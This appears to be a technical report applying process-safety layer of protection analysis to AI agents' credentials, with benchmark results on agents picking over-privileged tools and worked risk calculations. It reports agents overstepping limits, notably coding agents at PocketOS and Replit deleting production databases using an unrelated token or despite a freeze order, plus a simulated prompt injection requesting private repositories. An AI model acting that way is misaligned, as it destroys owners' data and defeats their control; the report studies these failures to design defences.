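In one test, three models fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result, but the owner had silently withdrawn permission to publish to production. The publishing service accepted all twelve forbidden releases when it checked only that the code was the expected version, and none when it also required current permission. In eleven of the twelve cases, the agent then published to a staging area, which had its own authorisation and which the instructions named as an alternative.

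For the database agent, a single-use grant could cover one list of records. If the agent tried to delete anything else, the database would refuse, and the analyst could count that as a protection layer. The grant would also limit the consequence, because the agent could delete only the listed records. But if a person had approved the wrong list, the database would still allow the deletion.

### Brokered credentials

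A broker holds the secret and uses it for the agent. In the vault that Kenney and colleagues tested for their own company, an administrator stores each secret and its service's web address in a record called a *connector*. The agent sees only the connectors' names. To call GitHub, it names the GitHub connector and describes the request. The vault adds the secret after the request has left the agent's program, provided the request is going to the stored address.

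In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on this arrangement. They searched the program's environment settings and 12 common file locations for secrets, and tried to obtain machine credentials from two cloud services. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached a secret. All 16 checks had the expected outcome, and the successful call to GitHub showed that the other results weren't due to a broken connection.

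An economic data service rejected one call outside this count because the connector put the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but the vault had not detected the mistake.

Sixteen successes are too few to establish a failure probability. Even if they had been repeated trials of the same event, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17 per cent. Kenney and colleagues don't estimate a failure probability, and they mention several attacks they didn't test, including redirects that might send a secret to another address.

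For some kinds of theft, a broker comes closer to an inherently safer design than the other credentials. The secret is never in the agent's program, so the agent couldn't copy it into a log or reveal it in conversation even if every check failed open. The analyst can strike out those scenarios as long as nobody also pastes the key into a prompt. But if the vault's address check failed, the vault might send the secret to an attacker's website, so that scenario stays on the worksheet, with the address check as a protection layer.

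The broker does not reduce misuse of the connector, so there would still be eight losses a year during writing tasks. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate connectors for reading and writing. This is also a least-privilege measure, and its effect needs to be calculated separately.

A broker keeps many secrets in one place, so the analyst also has to add a scenario in which an intruder gets into the vault. This is perhaps rarer than the theft of a single agent's key, but it can do more damage. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its customers had stored for their applications. Kenney and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the intruder took or used all of them.

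Some brokers also inspect the request. MiniScope's checker does this before adding the user's credential. *Sovereign Execution Broker* describes a proxy that enforces parameter limits that cloud permission systems can't express by themselves. Such a broker could refuse a command that deletes more than a hundred records. An analyst could count that refusal as a protection layer for tasks that require write access, where a read-only role offers no protection.

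### Entries for the worksheet

The table assumes that the initiating event in a misuse scenario is any wrongful request, whether or not the credential authorises it.

| Credential | What changes in the LOPA | Scenarios left over |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | Adds a protection layer against deletion during read-only tasks. Reduces the consequence of disclosure if it also hides sensitive data. | Disclosure of readable data; overload from large queries; deletion through inherited rights or stored procedures; deletion during writing tasks |
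| OAuth scope | Adds a protection layer against operations outside the scope. Reduces the consequence if it covers only one account or repository. | Wrong amount, recipient or record within the scope; a user approving a wider scope |
| Short-lived token | Makes the enabling condition for using a stolen token hold less often. Lowers the chance of a forgotten write permission. Reduces the consequence if it allows only one exact change. | Mistakes during the task that needed the token; a thief who uses the token at once; approval withdrawn before the token expires |
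| Brokered credential | Strikes out leaks of the secret from the agent's own program. | Misuse of the connector; a secret sent to the wrong address; theft from the broker itself |

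## What experiments and incidents show about narrower credentials

An analyst filling in a worksheet for the database agent needs to know how many wrongful requests the agent sends in a year, how many go through, and how many of those destroy something. Researchers have measured how agents use their permissions, but mostly in simulations, where no real data can be lost. Published accidents involve real losses, but nobody knows how many other agents did similar work without one.

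### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, the benchmark behind the earlier figure that 6 of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool in over 30 per cent of cases. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools. All six can complete the task, but three have more authority than it needs. For example, an agent answering a question about a user's calendar might have one tool that reads only the calendar and another that opens the whole workspace, including email and files.

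Each weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent calls it, and works on the second call. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count the scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose a stronger tool most often, at a rate of 64.9 per cent. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10 per cent. Many of these choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after one tool failed in 13 others, and after two failed in 35.

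In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. For three of the models they also tried a version in which no tool failed. Qwen3-8B then used a stronger tool in 8.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 56.6 per cent when the weaker tools failed at first. An analyst would therefore need to know how often tools fail in service. If one task in a hundred met such errors, the rate for Qwen3-8B would be about 8.6 per cent:

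0.99 × 8.1 + 0.01 × 56.6 ≈ 8.6

The two studies also got different results for some models. Yang and colleagues report 55.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 12.9 per cent in the rerun. The rerun used a different tool order and different serving software, and after its first error the model often called tools that didn't exist.

LOPA's rounding could tolerate a fourfold difference. A bigger problem is that an agent can choose too strong a tool without causing an accident. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's listed manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, which skips the usual checks. If it writes to the database correctly, the employee gets the right manager and the company loses nothing.

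ToolPrivBench therefore counts actions that simulated tools carried out, not harm, and it can't supply an initiating event frequency for lost records. It does suggest a cause for the worksheet, a temporary fault in the narrow tool that leads the agent to try a broader one. A permission refusal might have the same effect, but neither study tested this, because all six tools were always available to the agent.

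General safety training may not lower the rate of over-privileged choices either. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent on a separate test, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27 per cent.

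### Telling the agent what authority costs

*Elastic least privilege*, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, gives an agent a small amount of permanent authority and lets it lease more, up to a limit the agent's owner sets. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. Before the agent chooses a tool, it sees how much of the budget the extra authority would use per minute. It also sees how much its unused authority is consuming, and it can return that authority early. If the issuing service refuses a request, it gives the reason and any alternative that would use less of the budget.

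The cost depends on three things:

cost per minute = stiffness × sum over leases of (weight × repetition factor)

As mentioned earlier, the weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The repetition factor rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. *Stiffness* rises as the agent's session gets closer to a forbidden combination of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. Stiffness is 1.5 if the session involves one of these and 3 if it involves two. The issuing service always refuses a request that would add the third.

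In the paper's example, an agent that can read untrusted public comments has to repair a public code repository. The charge for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. The charge for reading and writing together is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, because writing to a public repository adds a way to send data out. The agent reads for six minutes, then adds write access for another six, at 14 units per minute because of the repeated request. The total charge is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have raised the charge to 240 units and given the agent write access for more than three times as long.

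These numbers come from an illustrative simulation in which the agent responds to prices as intended. Even if the service enforces the budget perfectly, the budget limits only how much authority the agent holds and for how long. The agent can still do harm within those limits, since it can disclose data in seconds.

The October rerun tested whether real models respond to such information. Parkinson and colleagues added a note to each tool's description with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared this with an instruction to use the least privilege, with both together, and with an irrelevant note about response times. Nothing stopped the agent from ignoring the information. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, were:

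| What the researchers added | Used a stronger tool before trying all weaker ones | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Note on response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Note on privilege | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege note and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

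The privilege note alone halved early use of stronger tools but hardly changed their use overall. In one scenario, the agent tried each weaker tool once, got three temporary errors, and then used the same stronger tool as before. With both the note and the instruction, it retried the first weaker tool, and the retry worked.

An analyst could easily take too much credit for this. The first column falls by a factor of 13 from the top row to the bottom, but the second falls by only half. A stronger tool that can delete the wrong records can do so whether the agent calls it second or fourth.

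Small changes to the text can also alter the rate. The irrelevant note about response times raised DeepSeek-v3.2's early use of stronger tools from 18.6 to 30.7 per cent. A company that has measured its agent's error rate may therefore need to measure it again after editing the tool descriptions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool, but without added information it finished only 19.9 per cent of the scenarios. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This would be safe for the database agent, but someone would still have to finish the job or tell the agent to try again.

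### Withholding permissions that a task doesn't need

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation measured what happens when a system decides which permissions to grant for each task. No agent ran and nobody attacked the system. The study used 600 made-up tasks, all legitimate, from six departments of a fictional company. Noyan trained the permission-predicting model described earlier on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100.

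Limiting each department to its usual permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the total weight, compared with granting all fifteen permissions. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised this to 84.4 per cent. Both figures include permissions the tasks needed, and 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one of those. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and also meet a standard for precision, but no setting did both.

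The 84.4 per cent is a reduction in the weight of permissions, not in risk, so an analyst shouldn't multiply an accident frequency by the remaining 15.6 per cent. On average, a task kept permissions with a weight of 4.85 out of 31, and only 0.53 of that was unnecessary. The tasks needed the other nine tenths or so, and an agent can misuse permissions that it needs. In the earlier example, the database agent sent eight of its ten wrongful delete requests during tasks that required write access. A system that predicted permissions perfectly would stop the other two, reducing losses by 20 per cent.

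Noyan also tested rules that forbid dangerous combinations of permissions. With the model working normally, the rules changed nothing. To simulate an attacker getting past the model, Noyan removed the model's prediction and left only the departments' limits and the rules. The rules then cut the weight of three departments' permissions by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent, but they also blocked 6, 22 and 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks.

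The worst result was in the data and analytics department, where a rule stopped agents from sending web requests if they could also read uploaded files. Every department could read uploaded files, so 28 of the 90 analytics tasks lost web access, though none of them involved an upload. Noyan suggests checking combinations of permissions only when an agent tries to use them, but the study didn't test this.

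The study measures permissions granted and withheld, which helps estimate how often a narrow grant would interrupt legitimate work. It does not measure how often wrongful requests occur or how likely a permission check is to fail.

### Permissions that go unused

Parkinson and colleagues cite two measurements of excess permissions. A 2023 Microsoft report found that users and programs in cloud systems used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held. A 2022 study of about 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub found that 99.8 per cent had more privileges than they needed. Both measurements predate most AI agents and neither covers them, but companies often connect agents to the same systems.

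The six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested overly broad scopes are more direct evidence about agents, though the sample is small. Xu shows that some of the excess comes from the permissions that services offer. Listing a user's Google Analytics accounts requires one method. Either of two minimal permissions allows it, but one covers 73 methods and the other covers 148. Even the first gives the agent access to 72 methods it doesn't need.

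Some services don't offer narrower credentials. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that the password in a Prisma Postgres connection can't be limited to certain tables or made read-only. A company that uses this service would have to restrict its agent somewhere else, such as in the tool server.

None of these measurements shows how often accidents happen. A permission can go unused for years and cause harm only once an agent uses it.

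### Two databases that agents deleted

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used a token from a file unrelated to its task. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

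Jer Crane, the founder, had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know that it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were lost too. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, and that its customers lost access to recent reservations. Crane later confirmed that the missing data had been recovered.

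Railway (2026) confirms in its changelog that an agent deleted a production database with a "long-lived account-scoped token it found on a developer's machine". The agent's reasons are less certain. News reports quote a confession it wrote when Crane asked it to explain, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what caused its action.

It isn't clear whether PocketOS could have used a narrow enough token. In Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab describes four levels of access, with account tokens as the broadest. A lower level might have kept the agent away from production, but Crane needed a token that could change domains and not delete volumes. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer called sungkhum asked after the incident whether Railway would change its systems, and a reply said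 that "scoped API keys would be nice".

Railway would have refused the deletion if the agent's token had been limited to domains. The agent could still have removed PocketOS's domains, making the company's service unreachable until someone restored them. It might also have kept looking for another credential.

Narrowing the credential that PocketOS meant the agent to use wouldn't have been enough, because the agent used a different one. The failure probability for the database agent's permission check included an entry for finding another credential, with an invented value of 0.02. The incident shows that the entry belongs there, but one case isn't enough to tell whether 0.02 is too high or too low.

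Railway responded by making volumes deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already were. This change didn't depend on narrowing the token. It would help even when an agent legitimately has permission to delete, as long as someone notices the mistake in time and the agent can't also cancel the recovery period.

The other case is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database. By the agent's count, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies.

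Lemkin's instruction didn't change the agent's access to the database, so it wasn't a permission check. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company had started to automatically separate development databases from production ones. The announcement suggests that customers like Lemkin had no automatic separation before.

With separate databases, the agent could still have destroyed the development copy and written faulty code that later damaged the production data. The design would pass the test in which every check fails open if the agent had no route to the production database, but if the agent could still find a production password, the separation would depend on a login check.

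Both cases involve harm that people noticed and reported, so they are stronger evidence that such accidents can happen than a simulation would be. To estimate how often they happen, an analyst would also need to know how many agents had similar access, how long they worked, and how many deletions their owners didn't report.

### How narrow permissions become broader

A company can give an agent narrow permissions and find a year later that they have grown. The experiments suggest how this could happen, although none followed an agent for that long.

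Refusals are one cause. In Noyan's test, 23 per cent of tasks lacked a permission they needed, so in practice an agent would have to ask for it or leave the task unfinished. Suppose the database agent does 1,000 tasks a year and asks for more access in 23 per cent of them. If people approve 93 per cent of its requests, as in the vendor's report cited earlier, they would extend its permissions about 214 times a year. If they forgot to withdraw one extension in a hundred, the agent would gain about two lasting permissions a year. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different settings and the one-in-a-hundred rate is invented.

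Many access requests can also make people careless, so the elastic least privilege proposal groups them. In its simulated attack, hidden instructions make an agent request access to one private repository after another. The owner sees a single request for 22 repositories from an agent whose task was to summarise comments, which should look more suspicious than 22 separate prompts. The proposal does not include a user study testing whether owners would notice.

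Some growth in an agent's permissions is deliberate. Under the same proposal, the system suggests that the owner make a permission permanent if the agent keeps leasing it, and remove permanent permissions that the agent no longer uses. Parkinson and colleagues warn that additions can each be reasonable but together give the agent too much authority. They add that frequent use shows only that the agent needs a permission, not that it is safe for the agent to hold it all the time.

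An agent can also gain authority without anyone changing its permissions, such as when a developer leaves a token in a file on the same machine. Agents in several 2026 tests reached systems that nobody had authorised them to use. A credential's intended purpose limits its use only if every system that accepts it checks that purpose. In an October 2026 attack on Railway, an internal system accepted a credential meant only for building software, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

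Convenient defaults may add to the problem. Railway's set-up page for coding agents shows a sample session in which the agent reports that it is "signed in as you". According to a summary on daily.dev, a developer news site, Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and limited consent instead of long-lived tokens stored on disk.

The failure probability for the database agent's permission check included a 1 per cent chance that the agent has the writing role because someone granted it by mistake or failed to withdraw it. Even if that figure is accurate when the company sets up the role, it becomes less accurate each time someone adds a permission and forgets to remove it. The company could track this by recording every permission it adds and when someone removes it, and by regularly searching the agent's machine for other credentials.

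## How the same restriction gets counted twice, with a worked calculation

An analyst can write that the read-only role cuts the frequency of the initiating event to a tenth, or that the database's permission check fails one time in ten. Both worksheets end with the same number, because multiplying by 0.1 gives the same result wherever it appears in the formula.

Where the company puts the credit determines what it has to measure. If the credit is in the initiating event frequency, the company must count the wrongful requests that the agent's credential authorises. If the credit is in a protection layer, the company must count every wrongful request, including those the database refuses, and test the database's check. The choice also changes how many layers appear on the worksheet, which matters at companies that require a fixed number.

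The other danger is that someone enters the factor twice. The person who estimates the initiating event frequency may allow for the read-only role without writing this down. Whoever fills in the protection layers then sees the role listed as a safeguard and credits it again.

### The database agent's worksheet

The numbers in this example are assumed and replace the ones used for the agent so far. The accident is the loss of thousands of customer records through a single command.

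- The agent does 20,000 tasks a year.
- In 1 task out of 10,000, it sends a wrongful destructive statement, meaning a command to delete thousands of records that the company wants to keep.
- It has the read-only role for 90 per cent of its tasks and the writing role for the rest.
- A separate program holds any command that would delete more than 100 records until a colleague approves it. One time in ten, a wrongful command gets past this step.
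- The company tolerates 0.01 losses a year, or one in a hundred years.

The agent sends 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 wrongful statements a year. The analyst assumes that these errors fall evenly across all tasks and that the database refuses every one sent during a read-only task. Only a tenth of them can then do any harm:

2 × 0.1 = 0.2 per year

The approval program stops nine out of ten of those:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per year

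This is one loss in fifty years, twice as many as the company tolerates. The analyst now notices that the read-only role isn't on the list of layers and adds it, with a failure probability of 0.1:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 per year

The worksheet now shows one loss in five hundred years, which easily meets the target, although nobody has changed the agent or the database. The last factor is wrong because the 0.2 includes only statements sent while the agent held the writing role. The permission check accepts all of these, so it can't reduce their number any further.

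Analysts are most tempted to look for another factor when a result just misses its target. Bridges and colleagues criticised the time-at-risk factors used by one client, which had set very strict limits, such as 0.00001 per year for an accident that could kill one person. The client could meet these limits only by multiplying in extra probabilities, such as the chance that a vessel ruptures or that someone is nearby. It had used each of those two incorrectly about 90 per cent of the time, and is now revising its rules and targets.

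The 0.02 figure is also doubtful, because it depends on the errors falling evenly across tasks. If half of them fall in the writing tasks, one wrongful statement a year reaches the approval program that the database would execute if it were approved. The company then loses records 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, which is fifty times the rate in the worksheet with the double credit.

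### Two scenarios, added together

The analyst can fix this by returning to the two earlier scenarios, one for read-only tasks and one for writing tasks. This also removes the need to assume that the check never fails. The figures in the table are based on a failure probability of 0.1 for the check and the assumption that half the errors fall in each kind of task.

| Scenario | Wrongful statements per year | Permission check fails | Approval program fails | Losses per year |
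|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tasks | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Writing tasks | 1 | No credit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | | | 0.11 |

The role now appears once, in the scenario where it works. The agent does 2,000 writing tasks a year and makes the error in one of them, so the writing scenario starts at 1 error per year. Only a tenth of tasks can write, but the figure of 2,000 already reflects that, so multiplying by 0.1 would count it twice.

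*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) applies the same rule to a fuel depot that fills its petrol tanks 50 times a year. If operators choose the wrong tank once in every 200 fillings, they make this error 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 times a year, with no further reduction for the time spent filling.

Chambers also shows why the scenarios have to be added together. The example tank can overfill for five reasons, including a stuck gauge and a wrong calculation of the free space. Taken one at a time, the most demanding causes require a shutdown with a failure probability of at most 0.017, which is safety integrity level 1. All five together require a failure probability of at most 0.0046, which is level 2. A depot that analysed each cause separately and designed for the worst one would install a shutdown that is not reliable enough.

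In the agent's table, the read-only scenario alone accounts for all of the 0.01 losses a year that the target allows, and the total of 0.11 is eleven times too high. To bring the total down to 0.01, a further layer would need a failure probability of at most 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.09. A recovery period for deleted records, like the one Railway introduced, might achieve this. Improving the read-only role wouldn't be enough, because even a perfect permission check would leave 0.1 losses a year from the writing tasks.

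The company may not know how its agent's errors divide between the two kinds of task, but it can try several possibilities:

| Share of errors in writing tasks | Losses per year | Highest failure probability for a further layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.164 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.05 |

In every row the company needs another layer, and one with a failure probability of 0.05 would be good enough, so it can decide without knowing the exact share. Engineers call this kind of recalculation a *sensitivity analysis*, and it seems to be rare. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overfilled and the vapour exploded. British fuel companies later submitted layer of protection analyses to the safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined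 15 of these and found a sensitivity analysis in only one.

### Error rates that already include the restriction

Double counting is harder to spot when the first credit is built into the data. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, point out that historical rates of human error already reflect the precautions in place when people made the errors. An analyst who reduces such a rate for the same precautions counts them twice.

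Suppose the company's database log shows two wrongful destructive statements in an average year, one refused and one accepted. An analyst who starts from a rate of two a year can give the role credit for the refusal. Giving the same credit after starting from the one accepted statement would count the role twice, because that rate already excludes the statement it blocked. Incident reports probably contain mostly accepted statements, since a refused command does no damage and few people would report one. A rate taken from incident reports therefore usually includes the effect of whatever scopes and roles the agents had at the time.

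Instructions to the agent can also be counted twice. One company in the Buncefield review multiplied its accident frequency by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures, and the reviewers suggested removing both factors. A line in an agent's prompt that forbids deletions without permission is comparable to training. If the agent's error rate of 1 in 10,000 was measured with that line in the prompt, the rate already includes any benefit from it.

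The company could measure the rate without the role's effect by giving the agent full rights on a disposable copy of the database and counting its wrongful deletions. It could then credit the role separately. This assumes the agent makes the same mistakes in the test as in service. That may be wrong, because a refused command can lead an agent to try something else.

Borrowed rates are more difficult, because the analyst may be unable to find out which precautions they include. Chambers and Pearson describe an engineer who said the company had records of its error probabilities but didn't know where they came from, only that the company had always used them. They also warn that two sources with the same value may not confirm each other, since one may have copied it from the other.

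### One component as both cause and safeguard

The company that took credit for staff training and fire alarms also wrongly took credit for its automatic tank gauge. It listed failure of this gauge as an initiating event, expected 0.5 times a year, and also counted the gauge's own high-level alarms as a protection layer with a failure probability of 0.3. Chambers and colleagues objected that a failed gauge can't raise its alarms. For this cause, the alarm credit reduced the calculated frequency from 0.5 to 0.15 per year, even though the alarms provided no protection.

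The permission check has the same problem in a scenario that begins when someone gives the agent the writing role by mistake. The approval program can still be a layer in that scenario, as long as it doesn't take its rules from the role.

An analyst can also hide a safeguard by leaving a scenario out. *More LOPA Misapplied*, a conference paper on common errors, lists using protective systems to justify calling a scenario non-credible. An analyst would make this error by ruling out deletions during read-only tasks because "the database would refuse". As with the strong vessel, the worksheet then has no line where anyone could question the assumption.

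### A milder consequence and a probability for the same limit

Suppose the company narrows the writing role so that it reaches only orders more than seven years old. Losing these would be less serious than losing current orders, so the company tolerates it ten times as often, at 0.1 per year. The writing tasks produce one wrongful statement a year, which is still ten times the tolerable frequency before any credit for the approval program.

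An analyst would count the narrower role twice by multiplying the frequency by 0.1 on the grounds that only one wrongful deletion in ten would have affected current orders. The result, 0.1 per year, appears to meet the limit. But the company got this higher limit because the milder category already assumes that no current orders are lost. The same restriction would therefore both raise the limit and reduce the frequency.

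The analyst could instead keep two scenarios. In the first, the agent deletes old orders once a year, and the company compares that frequency with the limit of 0.1. In the second, the restriction to old orders fails and the agent deletes current ones, and the company compares the frequency of this with the stricter limit of 0.01. The restriction counts as a layer only in the second scenario.

Safety engineers made a similar mistake about people in several of the Buncefield studies. They argued that few staff work near the tanks, so the area would probably be empty during an explosion, and then used the same low staffing to justify a low chance of death. Chambers and Pearson suggest treating such factors as a sequence, with each one conditional on those before it. The chance of death is then the chance that someone dies *given that* they are in the area when a large vapour cloud explodes.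 The number of staff on the site hardly affects that probability.

### Two restrictions that depend on one identity system

At one depot, a second operator confirmed the level in a tank before the first operator calculated how much petrol it could take. The depot's analysts gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one failure in a million. Chambers and Pearson considered 0.001 optimistic even for one operator, and objected to the multiplication because two people who work together influence each other. According to guidance they cite, a second check may reduce the error probability only slightly or, in some cases, not at all.

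An agent's token scope and database role can depend on each other in the same way. Many companies keep an identity system, a central record of users, programs and the groups they belong to. Suppose the authorisation server and the database both use the agent's group in this record to decide what it may do. If an administrator adds the agent to the maintenance group by mistake, the token and the role both become too broad. If each check has a failure probability of 0.1 and wrong group assignments cause most of the failures, the probability that both fail is close to 0.1, rather than the 0.01 expected if they failed independently.

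Restrictions that work differently can also fail together if a request can go around both. Suppose the approval program runs inside the tool server. An agent that finds an administrator's password in a backup script could connect directly to the database, and then neither the program nor the read-only role would affect it. In the earlier breakdown of the permission check's failures, another credential accounted for 0.02 of a total of 0.035. The chance that both safeguards fail is then:

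0.02 + 0.015 × 0.1 = 0.0215

Multiplying 0.035 by 0.1 would give 0.0035, a sixth of the correct figure. Moving the approval step into the database, where it applies to every account, would close this route unless the administrator's account can switch that step off.

People can be the shared component too. Bridges and colleagues don't allow an analyst to credit the same work group more than once in a scenario. If the engineer who assigns the agent's roles also approves its large deletions, the company should be wary of treating the role assignment and the approval as independent. An engineer who wrongly believes a table is obsolete might grant the role and approve the deletion for the same reason.

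### An enabling condition that depends on the event

The share of tasks with write access is misleading as an enabling condition because the agent's errors may be concentrated in those tasks. The correct factor is a conditional probability:

scenario frequency = initiating event frequency × P(condition, given that the event has occurred)

The relevant figure for the database agent is the share of its wrongful statements that come during writing tasks. That share was 50 per cent in the example, although only 10 per cent of tasks allowed writing. In the earlier example of the heated pipe in Houston, the factor would be 1 instead of 0.02 if freezing weather caused every power failure.

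The same mistake can occur inside the initiating event. Chambers and colleagues found studies that split an initiating event into several steps and multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can make the event seem far too rare. An analyst could do this with the agent's false belief about which database is live. Suppose the agent mistakes the production database for the test copy in one writing task out of 1,000, and separately, that it empties a whole table in one writing task out of 100. With 2,000 writing tasks a year, this gives:

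2,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.02 per year

But emptying whole tables may be routine on a test copy. If an agent that believes it is using the test copy does this half the time, the frequency is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 1 per year, fifty times higher.

The company can look for such a connection in its records, but at two wrongful statements a year, it would take about five years to collect ten. If errors fell evenly across tasks, the chance that five or more of the ten came from the writing tasks would be only about 0.2 per cent, so such a result would be strong evidence against an even spread. Until the company has enough records, it can set the factor to 1, as in the last row of the sensitivity table.

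### How a standard's drafters counted ignition once

The reactor example described earlier, from the draft annex to IEC 61511 that Frederickson reproduces, shows how to count a factor only once. The team enters 0.1 under process design for measures against ignition, such as explosion-proof electrical equipment. It enters another 0.1 for restricted access, because few people are allowed into the area.

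The plastic column can burst and release flammable vapour if either the cooling water or the steam control loop fails. The frequency of a release caused by cooling water failure is 10⁻⁷ per year, as calculated earlier, and the frequency of one caused by control loop failure is 10⁻⁶ per year. The second figure is ten times higher because the team does not count the control system as a protection layer when it caused the problem. The team then adds a shutdown that fails one time in a hundred, which reduces the two frequencies to 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

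For the final step, the annex has a general formula:

risk of death by fire = frequency of releases × P(ignition) × P(person in the area) × P(fatal injury)

The team has already used the probabilities of ignition and of a person's presence, so it leaves them out and multiplies only by the chance of a fatal injury, which it takes to be 0.5. The result is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Counting those two probabilities again would make the result a hundred times lower.

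The drafters also write down why the two factors are missing, because someone who knows the general formula might otherwise take the omission for a mistake and put them back. For the same reason, the table for the database agent has "no credit" in the writing scenario instead of a blank cell, which could look like an oversight.

Entering a factor early does change the meaning of every number after it. The figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ now covers only releases that ignite when someone is there, so the company couldn't use it to estimate how often the column pollutes the air. Similarly, the figure of 0.2 authorised statements a year doesn't measure how often the agent makes a mistake.

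A factor counted only once can still have the wrong value. Bridges and colleagues would give no credit for ignition in this example, because they assume that when high pressure breaks equipment, the electrical equipment attached to it also breaks and ignites the vapour. They also consider any calculated frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year meaningless, because nobody has enough experience to confirm it. They compare such results with those for nuclear power stations, whose owners calculated one core meltdown per million reactor-years. Bridges and colleagues count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per 1,800.

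### Evidence for the initiating event

The role's credit needs just as much evidence when it is moved from the list of layers to the initiating event frequency. Bridges and colleagues require the same validation, maintenance and audits for initiating events as for layers, but they find that some companies treat their layers as critical and neglect the initiating events. A scenario usually has several layers but only one initiating event, so an error in that event's frequency directly affects the result.

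Maintaining the value for equipment means work such as inspecting and calibrating a control loop. For people, it means training, checklists and drills. For the database agent, it would include checking that the agent still has the read-only role when it should, and remeasuring its error rate after a change to the model, prompt or tool descriptions. If the company includes the role's effect in the initiating event frequency, it also has to keep testing the permission check, even though the check no longer has its own line in the calculation.

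Estimating the error rate takes a lot of data. If the agent makes two errors in its first year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run average runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 errors a year. The top of that range is thirty times the bottom, a bigger difference than most single safeguards make. The company would need about 30,000 tasks without an error to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, by the same rule that requires 300 demands without a failure to show a probability below 0.01. The agent would take a year and a half to do that many tasks in service. A test on a disposable copy could be much faster, but its tasks would have to resemble the real ones. Chambers and Pearson cite guidance to prefer data from the actual operation, because manufacturers may test their products under ideal conditions. The same caution applies to error rates that an AI developer publishes for its own model.

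### Checking a worksheet

An analyst can check for double counting as follows.

1. Write the initiating event as one sentence. Next to its frequency, list every restriction that was active when someone measured or estimated it.
2. If a restriction applies only to some tasks, give the other tasks a separate scenario.
3. Imagine removing each restriction, and note which numbers in the scenario would change. In the calculation that gave 0.002, removing the read-only role would raise the initiating event frequency from 0.2 to 2 and the permission check's failure probability from 0.1 to 1. Two changes mean that the analyst has probably counted the role twice.
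4. Read the factors in order, taking all the earlier ones as given. Replace any probability that would change when read this way.
5. Compare the severity category and its limit with the factors. Remove any factor that the category already assumes.
6. Add the scenarios that lead to the same loss, and compare the total with the target.
7. Set the least certain factor to 1 and calculate again. If the total now misses the target, find evidence for that factor or add another safeguard.
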